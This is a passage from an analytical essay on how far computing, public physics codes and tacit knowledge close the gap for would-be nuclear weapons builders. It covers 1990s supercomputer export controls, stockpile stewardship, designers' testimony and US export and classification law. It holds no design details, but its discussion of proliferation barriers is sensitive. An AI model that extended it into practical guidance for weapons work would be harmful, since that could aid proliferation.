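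Johnston gives the computers' speed as about 4,500 MTOPS, more than double the limit for a military user. Edward McCracken, the head of Silicon Graphics, said Russian officials had told the company that the computers were for environmental science. The customer, an institute for technical physics, was the laboratory under another name. A 1995 Commerce Department handbook for exporters listed it as a nuclear weapons design facility, and the laboratory's own website described its work on nuclear explosives. Milhollin told Congress that without the minister's boast, Americans would probably never have heard of the sale.

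IBM computers also reached a second laboratory, Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. GAO counts 17 machines sent illegally to a Russian weapons laboratory, while McLoughlin and Fergusson give 16 for Arzamas-16. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and was fined the maximum of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move the computers to a commercial computing centre, which opened in the same town in October 1999.

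An earlier and more orderly proposal came in the early 1990s, when Ivan Sofronov, the head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, wrote a paper on export controls with two of the later Stanford authors and two other Russians. *High-Performance Computing*, by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, suggested looser controls, especially for types of computer that had already sold 100,000 or more, if US officials could monitor detailed logs of how Russians used the machines.

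Congress reacted to the Russian and Chinese cases with a law that President Clinton signed in November 1997. Exporters now had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Several agencies then had ten days to object, and if any did, the company had to apply for a licence. The department also had to check on each machine after delivery.

### The auditors against the Commerce Department

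GAO did not dispute the Stanford study's account of how fast computers were improving, but it complained that officials had relaxed the rules on too little evidence. The study, by Goodman and colleagues, described machines as "uncontrollable" without data showing how many had leaked to countries of concern, and without estimating what it would cost to stop the leaks. It suggested that a type of computer becomes hard to track once between 200 and several thousand units exist, a range GAO thought too vague to base a rule on. The government had also asked the researchers to assess what countries of concern could do with such machines, but they did not. The lead author told GAO that the government didn't have the data.

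The Defense Department made no threat assessment because nobody had asked it to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how fast computers could help foreign nuclear programmes, but the Commerce Department said it played no part in the decision. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military limit for tier 3 at 2,000 MTOPS, when the study they relied on had concluded that computers below 4,000 MTOPS could no longer be controlled.

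GAO's companion report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), examined whether tier 3 countries could have bought their computers elsewhere. It found that US companies' subsidiaries dominated foreign markets, that Japan and Germany had similar controls, and that no US exporter could name a tier 3 sale it had lost to a foreign rival. China and India built small numbers of fast computers, using American technology or microprocessors. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction.

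William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, gave the best defence of the relaxation at a Senate hearing in September 1998, transcribed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). He said GAO had asked the wrong question. He argued that a weapons programme might need four or five computers, or perhaps ten, rather than the thousands a market needs, and that Washington couldn't expect to keep so few from a determined government. His staff had searched the internet and found sellers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel, many of them offering used machines above 2,000 MTOPS. He then showed the hearing a new IBM chip, smaller than a fingernail, that would by itself run at well over 2,000 MTOPS when it went on sale.

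He also argued that computers were not a "choke point" for weapons production. Designers had developed the existing US nuclear arsenal with less computing power than many 1998 workstations had. Skill in software design, experience of building weapons, manufacturing techniques and good test data all mattered much more. The international groups that controlled nuclear, missile, chemical and biological exports did not list computers. The Wassenaar Arrangement did, but it had inherited the item from its predecessor, CoCom.

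Reinsch admitted that the administration had first asked what it could control and only then considered national security. GAO wanted the opposite order, which has some merit, because a government that doesn't know which uses of a computer would hurt it can't tell whether an expensive, leaky control is still worth having for the delay it causes. But Goodman and Reinsch were right on the narrower question of what would happen to the market. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, above the level that the Stanford study had called uncontrollable nine years earlier. Better evidence in 1995 probably could not have made a 2,000 MTOPS limit last.

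### The Cox committee

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate transfers of technology to China, and the public version of its report came out in May 1999. The committee judged that China was using fast computers in its nuclear weapons work, and it wanted tighter controls. It accepted that designing warheads did not require fast computers, but argued that they were useful, to a degree that depended on the user's software, programming skill and data from past tests.

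According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the committee also found that Chinese users were linking slower machines to get around the limits, that the line between private and state companies was too blurred for an exporter to identify the final user, and that China had resisted inspections. The committee recommended an annual threat assessment and penalties if China didn't accept open checks on how it used the machines. The Clinton administration agreed that sales should be for commercial purposes only, but thought it wasteful to visit every site regardless of the buyer or how often inspectors had already been there.

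The committee and Reinsch disagreed about policy, but both thought that a computer was worth much less to a weapons programme without software, skill and test data. Reinsch took this as a reason not to fight over the hardware, while the committee was concerned with a country that already had some of the software, skill and data.

### How the thresholds rose and MTOPS went

The limits went on rising after the 1997 law, under both parties. These are the tier 3 licence thresholds, in MTOPS, by date of announcement:

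| Date | Civilian users | Military users |
|---|---|---|
| In force from January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | same limit |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | same limit |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | same limit |

In six years the civilian limit rose 27-fold and the military limit 95-fold. Reinsch had told the Senate that chips doubled in performance every 18 months, which would give a 16-fold increase over the same period. The limits rose faster partly because manufacturers were putting more processors into each machine. The January 2002 figure was the rating of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, and the change reportedly let companies sell that server to tier 3 countries without a licence.

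Harold Johnson, who had presented GAO's findings in 1998, criticised the reasoning again in *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000). He told the Senate that officials justified each increase by calling the machines "widely available" and "uncontrollable", and that no law or regulation defined either term. He agreed that faster computers were spreading, partly because the government hardly controlled the parts. A civilian buyer in China or Russia could import processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS each without a licence and assemble them there.

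Assembly also made MTOPS obsolete. The measure described a single machine, but by the late 1990s users could join many cheap computers into a cluster. MTOPS ignored memory and the connections between computers, both of which heavily affect a cluster's performance. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputers Central to Nuke Test Ban's Failure* reported in 1999 that even the US weapons laboratories' new supercomputers were essentially large collections of commercial computers. Stanford's follow-up study of 1998, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, still found hardware controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past". It reported difficulty finding any application that strongly met all three premises at once.

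Between December 2000 and April 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, called for an end to MTOPS. The Defense Science Board preferred controls on software, while CSIS thought that no single measure could work. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured dropping the computer controls altogether, but the 1997 law prevented him from doing so. An attempt to repeal its computer provisions failed in the House in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

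In December 2005 the Wassenaar members adopted a replacement called adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications of long decimal numbers, which make up most of the arithmetic in scientific programs, and is expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. As of January 2006 the United States had not yet written it into its own rules.

The US government returned to hardware thresholds in 2022, this time to limit China's access to AI chips. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the new rules set one limit on total processing power and another on the speed of connections between chips, a factor MTOPS had left out.

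### The old limit and an ordinary laptop

A 2004 desktop performed at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, which was three to six times the 1996 limit of 2,000 MTOPS and 31 to 62 times the 1992 limit of 195 MTOPS. Makers don't rate current laptops in MTOPS, so comparing them with these limits is less exact.

Apple gives a speed of 2.6 teraflops for the graphics processor in its M1 chip, which went into ordinary laptops in 2020. Dividing that by the old limit gives

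$$\frac{2.6 \times 10^{12}}{2{,}000 \times 10^{6}} = 1{,}300$$

The two figures don't measure the same thing. MTOPS came from a formula that combined several kinds of operation, while Apple's figure covers only decimal arithmetic at fairly low precision, on a processor that suits some programs much better than others. But even if the ratio is ten times too high, a six-year-old laptop still has 130 times the speed at which a sale to a Russian or Chinese military user needed a licence in 1996.

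Even a true 1,300-fold gain in speed would make a Monte Carlo result only about 36 times more precise, and no more accurate.

### A first device and a refined one

In December 1997 Congress asked the Energy Department what effect fast computers would have on nuclear programmes in tier 3 countries. The department finished its study in June 1998, and GAO published the main conclusions. The study found that the effect depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether the country had good test data. China stood to gain most, especially if a ban stopped all testing. Russia would gain less, because it had tested so much already. A new nuclear state would probably be able to make only rudimentary weapons of simple design, and the department concluded that personal computers were adequate for those.

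People on both sides of the export dispute had said much the same. Milhollin, who wanted to stop the sales, conceded that they made no difference to a first bomb. Reinsch, who wanted to allow them, told the Senate that anyone could do weapons design on an office PC. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that designers made the first atomic weapons with slide rules. This understates the computing at Los Alamos, which had rooms full of punched-card machines, but those were also slow by later standards.

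So people with opposing interests agreed that, for a first crude device, the hardware part of the calculation gap had closed by 1998 at the latest. But the Energy Department's conclusion was only about the hardware. A designer would still have to know what to calculate, and the three physicists at Livermore had spent much of their time working that out.

Everyone agreed that faster computers helped with advanced warheads, but nobody in the public debate could say by how much. The main reason, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, is that simulations of nuclear explosions rely on codes and data that come partly from real tests. Few countries have carried out such tests, and those that have guard the results closely. A country without those results would have little to check its simulations against, even with the fastest computer on the market.

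## What codes could not replace after nuclear testing stopped

The United States, one of the few countries with such test results, stopped adding to them in 1992, when it voluntarily ended underground nuclear testing. Its weapons laboratories then had to rely on computers, old data and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Because they had some of the best computers in the world, the other things they asked for are good evidence of what computing alone can't supply.

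Before 1992, designers used computers to estimate whether a proposal was feasible and test explosions to find out whether it worked, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023). They then calibrated the code by adjusting it until it agreed with the test measurements. A calibrated code could predict the effect of a small change to a tested design, but not of a large one.

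After testing ended, the weapons' materials aged, suppliers stopped making some of them, and manufacturing methods changed, so a refurbished warhead was never quite the same as the tested version. The National Academies committee warned that the codes used for the current arsenal might not be valid after a change in a weapon's design, manufacturing or even age.

The US government responded with a programme called stockpile stewardship. Each year, its staff take some weapons apart to look for defects, run experiments and simulations, and certify whether each type is still usable. One alternative was to replace ageing weapons with identical copies of tested designs, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* describes as closer to the Russian approach. Copying would have required less judgement. The United States instead let its weapons change over time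 and relied on its scientists to decide whether each change mattered.

This arrangement may not last. In autumn 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that a different department does the testing, and that later statements from the administration didn't clarify whether Trump meant explosions. That September, NNSA, the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories, carried out an experiment in Nevada that used only chemical explosives (NNSA, 2026). Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would give those countries a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. That worry makes sense only if computers haven't eliminated the advantage of having test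 data.

### What the laboratories needed besides computers

In 2003 a Senate committee wanted to know what computers the stewardship programme needed. NNSA gave the question to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence. Its members visited three laboratories, heard more than five days of briefings and questioned a panel of young designers about working with the codes.

*Requirements for ASCI* (Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2003) supported the laboratories' case for more hardware. ASCI was their computing programme, and its users wanted about twice as much computer time as it had. But only about 15% of its budget went on buying large computers. JASON described the programme as also including the codes, the validated science behind them, experienced people and links with outside researchers.

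The fastest of the machines had a theoretical peak of 20 teraflops, only about eight times Apple's figure for its 2020 laptop chip, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. If a weapons laboratory's advantage were mostly hardware, little of its lead over outsiders would remain.

Schwitters and colleagues wrote of that hardware's limits that "No foreseeable calculation can substitute for experiment." One reason was that an experiment can reveal something nobody expected. The other was that scientists didn't understand some of the physics well enough to calculate it, however fast the computer. The codes filled such gaps with simplified models and adjustable parameters. JASON expected better computers to reduce the adjusting but not end it.

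A user can tune a code's adjustable parameters to match one result for the wrong reason. The laboratories tried to address this by "baselining", which meant simulating many old tests, potentially hundreds, with a single consistent approach so that they could remove the special adjustments made for each test. This was among the heaviest computing jobs in the programme.

JASON also thought that a giant simulation taking months was of limited use for building understanding. In its view, people learned more from long series of similar, smaller runs in which they changed one or a few inputs and saw how much the result changed. Experiments then calibrated that understanding, and the two together supported the engineering judgement on which the weapons programme had always depended. JASON warned against making a complete "button to bang" simulation the only goal.

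This partly helps an outsider, because cheap computers are well suited to many modest runs. But these runs show only how the code responds to its inputs, so without the experiments an outsider could understand the code very well and still be wrong about how real systems behave.

### Fifty thousand times more computing

By 2022 the United States had its first exascale computer, which can do at least a billion billion operations a second, 50,000 times the peak of the best machine JASON saw. If faster computers could replace test data, some sign of it should have appeared by then.

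The National Academies committee found that the tools essential to designing the existing arsenal still relied heavily on calibration with old test data. It wanted more computing partly to reduce this dependence, because better simulations might let designers consider changes with little or no testing history. It also expected demand to outgrow the planned machines, with some single calculations taking weeks or months even on an exascale computer.

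In its summary, the National Academies committee called verification, validation and the estimation of uncertainty "of paramount importance". In 2023, before language models could do much with a physics code, it thought AI would probably complement physics-based simulation without replacing it. The committee's finding about test data is less likely to be out of date than this forecast, because it doesn't depend on the user's skill.

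Even with their computers, codes and data, the laboratories also needed skilled people, who were in short supply. The committee thought that recruiting and keeping them was perhaps the laboratories' biggest challenge, because technology companies paid more and security rules made it hard to hire from abroad.

Confidence in simulation has grown. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S. Has Enough Nuclear Weapons to Destroy the World* quotes Rob Neely, who coordinated advanced computing at Livermore, as saying in 2019 that twenty years earlier people would have laughed at the idea of fielding a new warhead without a live test. He expected Livermore's next supercomputer to make this possible for one planned warhead. Designers who spoke to the Institute for Advanced Study's author were also confident in the arsenal, citing the agreement between experiments and codes and their agreement with one another.

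The laboratories had an interest in much of this, because stewardship paid for their computers, experiments and staff. In 1999 a critic at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told the Los Angeles Times that existing engineering techniques could keep the arsenal reliable without great advances in simulation. He suspected the real purpose was to develop new weapons. His objection doesn't help an outsider much, because the knowledge he thought the United States could rely on came from decades of testing.

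### What designers told two sociologists

University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that knowledge embodied in people is crucial to developing nuclear weapons, and that the world could therefore partly lose the ability to make them. They contrasted this tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and therefore stored and copied (definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

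They used three kinds of evidence: the wartime project, the testimony of designers, and the history of other countries' programmes. The book version of the article, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, begins with how badly the first designers underestimated the job. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought making a bomb would be easy once the plutonium existed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Much of the extra work was engineering, which the physicists had barely considered.

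The testimony comes from interviews with more than 40 current and retired staff of Los Alamos and Livermore, mostly between 1989 and 1991. By then a typical weapons code had between 100,000 and a million lines. The designers used these codes constantly but didn't think the codes could work everything out from basic physics. They told MacKenzie that nobody used a new code until it had reproduced the results of earlier tests.

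Even a code that matched a test could mislead designers. A test gave mostly overall results, so several different models might explain the same explosion. One designer worried that each model could look fine in some circumstances and be "completely wrong" in others, without anyone knowing when. Designers needed to validate codes against real explosions, but someone still had to judge how far to trust that validation.

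Designers called this ability judgement, and several called it an art: a feel for what would work and which parts of a code's output to believe. One designer tried to put it into a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Designers estimated that a newcomer with a relevant physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s by one interviewee's count, and about 70 by another's.

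Designers learned judgement from each other. Younger designers took their simulations and their interpretations of experiments to senior colleagues who had been through tests. No design went into production without extensive review, and the reviews could be brutal. One designer said that perhaps one proposal in 20 reached a test and he had seen men in tears. The sociologists concluded that judgement belonged to the group as well as to its members.

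Designers had a motive for saying all this, because many of them opposed a test ban in those years and their case was stronger if codes depended on tests and experienced people. MacKenzie accepts that this may have coloured the interviews. He replies that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have liked to think their programs were enough. His reply is fair, and the textbook story is also hard to explain as lobbying.

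### Countries that tried to copy a bomb

The third kind of evidence resembles a natural experiment. If written knowledge were enough, a country with someone else's plans should have found the weapon easy to build.

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of an American bomb. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that his scientists had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, but Britain still took five years and ended up with a different design. US officials have said that China gave Pakistan a tested design, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

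These times don't measure the difficulty of design alone, because all three countries also had to produce their own fissile material. MacKenzie admits that nobody can say how long design would have taken by itself. Livermore didn't have this problem. Its staff could use American material and read Los Alamos's documents, but their first two tests, in 1953, failed embarrassingly and a third, in 1954, was a disappointment. They had deliberately tried something new, however. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie counts as evidence against a strong version of his own argument.

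Iraq is the most useful case for studying the calculation gap because it had the computers. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it had plenty of money and computing power, a large technical workforce, a thorough collection of published science and some relevant computer programs. Inspectors later found at least five designs. A leading US weapons designer judged them all "primitive", though each was better than the last, and Iraq hadn't settled on a practical one. MacKenzie cites a source describing the shortage of skilled people as the programme's "Achilles heel".

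Iraq's example fits the idea that a lack of skill held the country back more than a lack of hardware, but doesn't prove it. Iraq was still far from having enough fissile material, partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, so it could not have built a bomb even with a finished design. Its designers were also improving, and might have finished a design with a few more years.

### How the knowledge could decay

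If judgement is held by people, it can be lost when they leave. Interviewees described an early example from the three years after 1958 when the United States voluntarily stopped testing. Designers relied more on their codes, and some senior staff left towards the end of the period. One interviewee recalled that people started to believe their calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". Another said that people began to lose touch with reality. After testing resumed, one test showed that designers had badly underestimated something that affected many of the weapons.

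People came to trust the codes more during those three years because there were no tests to prove them wrong, though the codes themselves had not become worse.

The sociologists expected a permanent ban to have a larger effect, because simulations had come to look much more convincing. Some designers agreed. When Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff in 1993 to discuss its future, one said the "scary part" was that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify untested weapons. The confidence that designers at Livermore later expressed may therefore show that stewardship worked, or it may be the false confidence their predecessors had warned about. Outsiders can't tell which without the classified evidence, and even insiders might need a nuclear test to be sure.

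The idea of "uninvention" follows from this. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, a country that wanted nuclear weapons again would have to repeat some of the original work, even with complete records. That would take time, and inspectors or spies might notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) also includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

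MacKenzie gives three reasons not to overstate this. Everyone now knows the bomb is possible, which encourages people to persist. Some of the skill exists elsewhere, for example in the nuclear power industry. And past programmes may have made the job harder than necessary, because their goal was an arsenal rather than one crude device.

### Does a novice need what the laboratories need?

The third reason is the biggest obstacle to applying the laboratories' experience to novices. A laboratory must certify, without testing them, that complex, ageing warheads will work years from now under harsh conditions, while someone making a first crude device might be satisfied if it worked at all.

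JASON's review supports this distinction. Schwitters and colleagues found that some requirements written for Cold War scenarios led to very demanding simulations, and suggested relaxing any requirements that were no longer worth the cost. So some of the laboratories' need for computing came from military requirements, which a group without a military customer would not have inherited.

The interviews have the same limitation. All but the oldest interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, designed close to the limits of what would work. Everyone involved agreed that judgement mattered for these weapons. For simpler ones, MacKenzie calls its role "more disputable" and quotes the view that much of the physics is "quite forgiving". In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nothing in their research ruled out a crude device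 made fairly quickly by people prepared to take short cuts. They add that South Africa did this to some extent, and that US intelligence knew about its programme in reasonable detail.

Livermore's need for exascale computers, records of past nuclear tests and decades of apprenticeship does not show that a novice needs them too.

But a lower standard only allows a novice's answer to be less accurate. It doesn't help the novice tell whether the answer is roughly right or nonsense, and a mistake in setting up a code can produce either. A laboratory designer who gets a strange result can compare it with old tests or show it to somebody who has seen many of them. A novice can do neither, and may not realise that the result is strange. Even the three physicists of the Nth Country Experiment needed Livermore's reviewers to tell them that they had succeeded.

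The test pause that began in 1958 suggests how serious this could be. Experienced designers, with real test data and expert colleagues to consult, became overconfident in their codes within three years. A group of novices would start with neither. They could practise on civil problems with published measurements, which would catch many ordinary errors, but they would still have to guess how far that success carried over to weapon design.

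A state could get around part of this by building its own design community. The Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without much personal contact with earlier designers, so a newcomer can develop judgement through its own experiments and arguments instead of inheriting it from an existing laboratory. But those programmes employed hundreds or thousands of people for years. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a new nuclear state needs, and computing power is only one item, alongside fissile material, several kinds of specialist, money, and institutions that can manage a large project.

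There is very little evidence about whether a small group could build a nuclear weapon. In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that people who had obtained the material could make a crude weapon with ordinary equipment and public knowledge. Teller dismissed the idea of a bomb secretly built in a garage as a myth. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis. He and his co-authors still thought it possible, but said the group would need people from several specialities, some with practical experience. MacKenzie finds the later version more convincing but doesn't rule out the earlier one, because there is no public record of anyone trying.

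People who think tacit knowledge protects against novices can therefore cite every well-documented weapons programme, all of which were large and slow. But those programmes were trying to build something better than a crude device. People who disagree can point to the lower standard a crude device has to meet, and to the foreign programmes whose first tests worked. However, they can't cite a small group that has built one, with or without a computer.

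I think the first group has the better evidence about states, and neither has much about anyone else.

The age of this evidence is another reason for caution because, as MacKenzie notes, the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people write skills down or build them into machines. Wartime operators had to wire their calculations by hand, a skill nobody needs now. The judgement that one designer couldn't get into a textbook has been harder to write down or automate, and a novice with a good code would lack it most.

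## How physics codes became public, and what stays controlled

For many civil problems, a novice can now get a good code without dealing with a weapons laboratory. This access has its origins in the early 1960s at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee, which was running many nuclear experiments. Its director, the reactor designer Alvin Weinberg, wanted to make sure the results weren't lost. According to ORNL, he had served on a presidential commission on how to handle the growing volume of nuclear information. In November 1962 the laboratory opened a centre for information on radiation shielding. The centre is now called the Radiation Safety Information Computational Center (RSICC) and mainly distributes software.

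Shielding codes were well suited to sharing because so many people needed the same calculation. A hospital has to know how thick to make the walls of a treatment room, and a space agency has to estimate the dose an astronaut receives inside a spacecraft. Accelerator laboratories and waste stores have similar problems, governed by much the same equations. Few hospitals could justify writing a neutronics code to design one room. RSICC says it exchanges codes with other countries partly to avoid developing the same ones twice.

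Developers benefit too, because the centre packages and advertises their programs for free, and users send back corrections and cite the code in their papers. Universities wanted software for teaching, and they receive about half of the roughly 4,000 packages the centre sends out each year. Timothy Valentine, the centre's director, told ORNL that students learn on the tools they will later use at work.

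Hydrodynamics software had an even larger civil market, and most of its civil users have no connection with nuclear work. Engineers use it to design aircraft, engines and pumps, and weather services use it for forecasts. Astrophysicists publish their codes partly so that competing groups can check their simulations of events such as supernovae.

### Three ways to get a code

The most open form of access is open-source publication. Anyone can download OpenMC, a Monte Carlo code that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, then read it, change it and pass it on. Geant4, which particle physicists developed to simulate their detectors, is also free to download. Nobody has to approve the users, and the developers may never learn who most of them are.

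MCNP, a Monte Carlo code from Los Alamos, is available only to registered users. The laboratory has distributed it through the Oak Ridge centre since 1983, and Valentine (2023) describes the centre as its sole distributor. Users include reactor designers, medical physicists and the engineers of ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. Each user applies by name and signs a licence. *Knowledge management*, a paper on the centre's role, explains that some of the centre's packages include the source code and others only an executable version. Someone with only the executable can run the solver but can't easily inspect or alter it.

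The codes are widely distributed despite registration. ORNL reported about 10,000 active customers in more than 100 countries at the centre's sixtieth anniversary in 2022. In the previous 11 years, a staff of six had distributed more than 35,000 copies of MCNP and SCALE, ORNL's own code. That is about 3,200 a year, or roughly four-fifths of the centre's total if 4,000 packages was a typical year.

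RSICC staff also answer registered users' technical questions, sort out discrepancies and help with installation. The centre publishes corrections in a monthly newsletter and runs workshops. Users therefore get some of the skill along with the software, but only the skill of running it on civil problems.

Other codes stay inside the organisations that wrote them. Reactor companies keep some private for commercial reasons, and weapons laboratories keep theirs private because the programs contain secrets or depend on them. The designers MacKenzie interviewed didn't trust a weapons code until it had reproduced the results of old nuclear tests, so an outsider who obtained one would still lack the records needed to check it.

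### What US law controls

US law has separate rules for nuclear technology, for exports in general and for information about nuclear weapons. They treat some ordinary activities very differently:

| A person in the United States | Main rules | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts an unclassified physics code that they have the right to release | Export Administration Regulations and Part 810 | Outside both |
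| Sends an unpublished civil reactor code to a foreign company | Part 810 | Usually no advance approval for 51 destinations, but a report is due; approval needed elsewhere |
| Gives a foreign customer a seminar on published reactor information | Part 810 | Outside if everything in it is public; unpublished analysis may be covered |
| Works out new information about weapon design | Restricted Data | Presumed classified until officials decide |

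The Department of Energy's *10 CFR Part 810* restricts helping other countries produce "special nuclear material", meaning plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. It also covers ordinary power reactors, because plutonium forms in their fuel. The regulation applies to both assistance and technical data, which includes computer codes that can "directly or indirectly affect the production of special nuclear material".

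RSICC's *Software Export Control Agreement* of June 2016, which users of the Oak Ridge centre sign, places MCNP under Part 810, along with RELAP, a program for coolant flow in reactors. Users promise that their work has no direct or indirect connection with weapons of mass destruction. The agreement bars citizens of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. It also describes a policy under which the Energy Department reviews requests for any of the centre's codes from people in countries without general approval.

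In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026) announced the 51st approved destination. Exporters must still report what they send, and the most sensitive technologies, such as enrichment and reprocessing, need specific permission whatever the destination.

Part 810 doesn't apply to publicly available technology, which includes anything already published or prepared for publication. The Commerce Department's export rules have a similar exclusion. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software once anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction, and posting it on a public website is enough. The text in force on 13 August 2026 has two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that are ready to load into a machine to make a gun. The government can therefore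 keep control of software after publication, but it had not done so for general physics codes. Its latest effort, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, tightened controls on AI chips.

Two codes that do similar work can have different legal status because of how their developers released them. MCNP and OpenMC are both general-purpose Monte Carlo codes, but the Oak Ridge form puts MCNP under Part 810, while anyone can download OpenMC.

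However, a developer isn't always free to publish. The export rules' guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gives the example of a researcher whose Energy Department grant requires clearance before publication. Publishing without clearance would not break the export rules, but the researcher could face penalties under other laws.

### Restricted Data

Secrecy about weapons has a separate legal basis. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress continued the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls", as the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes them, and created a category called Restricted Data. The August 2026 rules, in eCFR's *§ 1045.5 What is the purpose of this part?* and the sections that follow it, define this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material,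 or its use to produce energy, except data the government has declassified.

Read literally, that would cover much of reactor engineering. In practice, officials have declassified a great deal, and they start with presumptions about whole subjects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), they had to presume that basic science, including mathematics, theoretical and experimental physics, and engineering, was unclassified, but they could make exceptions for particular information.

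New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is classified from the start and stays classified until an Energy Department official decides otherwise. This is why the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed clearances to read their own notebooks. The rules cover electronic files as well as paper, so a general solver can be public while a user's input or results contain Restricted Data.

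The department can classify private work, but this power is awkward to use. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can classify information that a private person has generated, and they must do so in writing. CustomsMobile's *§ 1045.90*, a copy of the rule from May 2025, says that the department must then announce the decision publicly, though without details. The department also can't classify work it doesn't know about. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

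The Energy Department also restricts some unclassified information. Its definition, as reproduced by FindLaw, includes technical information whose unauthorised release could "significantly increase the likelihood" of someone illegally producing a nuclear weapon.

These laws also treat skill as something a person can export. Part 810 defines assistance to include instruction, training and "working knowledge". The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* discusses a company that wants to give a foreign customer seminars on published reactor information. The published material is exempt, but the company's own unpublished analysis of it may not be. The definitions date from 2015 and don't address whether a language model's explanation would count as assistance.

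### What a user no longer has to write

Writing a general neutronics code takes a lot of work. The sampling procedure is simple to describe, but the program has to follow particles through arbitrary shapes and run on many processors without counting anything twice. Each part has to be tested against known answers, and a small mistake may show up only in an unusual geometry. Los Alamos has been releasing versions of MCNP for four decades, and other specialists have spent much of their careers on similar programs.

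Someone using a public code starts with most of this work done. A graduate student with a civil shielding problem can run the code directly, change one input and run it again the same afternoon, whereas the Nth Country physicists depended on Livermore's staff for every run.

This is probably the largest effect public software had on the calculation gap. With only cheap, fast computers, outsiders would still have faced years of programming.

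The benefit applies to the parts of the code that others have tested. A user who rewrites part of it has to verify the changes. A rarely used option may have had little testing, even in a well-known program. Installing the code on a new machine can also introduce errors, which is one reason to run its standard test problems first.

### Where a code's record runs out

Public access did much less for validation, which has to be done for each kind of problem. A simple case from fluid flow shows why. When a small ball moves slowly through a liquid, the liquid's stickiness causes nearly all the drag. A programmer can leave out the liquid's inertia, meaning its tendency to keep moving, and get much simpler equations. These give a drag coefficient, a standard measure of drag, of

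$$C_D = \frac{24}{Re}$$

where $Re$, the Reynolds number, is the ball's speed times its diameter times the liquid's density, divided by its viscosity.

A grain of silt a twentieth of a millimetre across, sinking through water, has a Reynolds number of about 0.1. The formula gives a drag coefficient of 240, within about 2% of the true value, so a code based on these equations would closely match measurements of silt. But a marble one centimetre across, moving through water at ten centimetres a second, has a Reynolds number of about 1,000. The formula then gives 0.024, while measurements give 0.4 to 0.5, so the calculated drag is too low by a factor of nearly 20.

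Verification would find nothing wrong in either case, and the marble calculation finishes without an error message. The equations leave out an effect that is tiny for silt and dominant for marbles. A finer grid or a faster computer would bring the answer closer to 0.024.

Anyone who has studied fluid flow would recognise this mistake. It is harder to see when the problem has many variables, as most do. Suppose a code's results depend on five independent conditions, and measurements cover half of the plausible range of each. The tested region then contains at most

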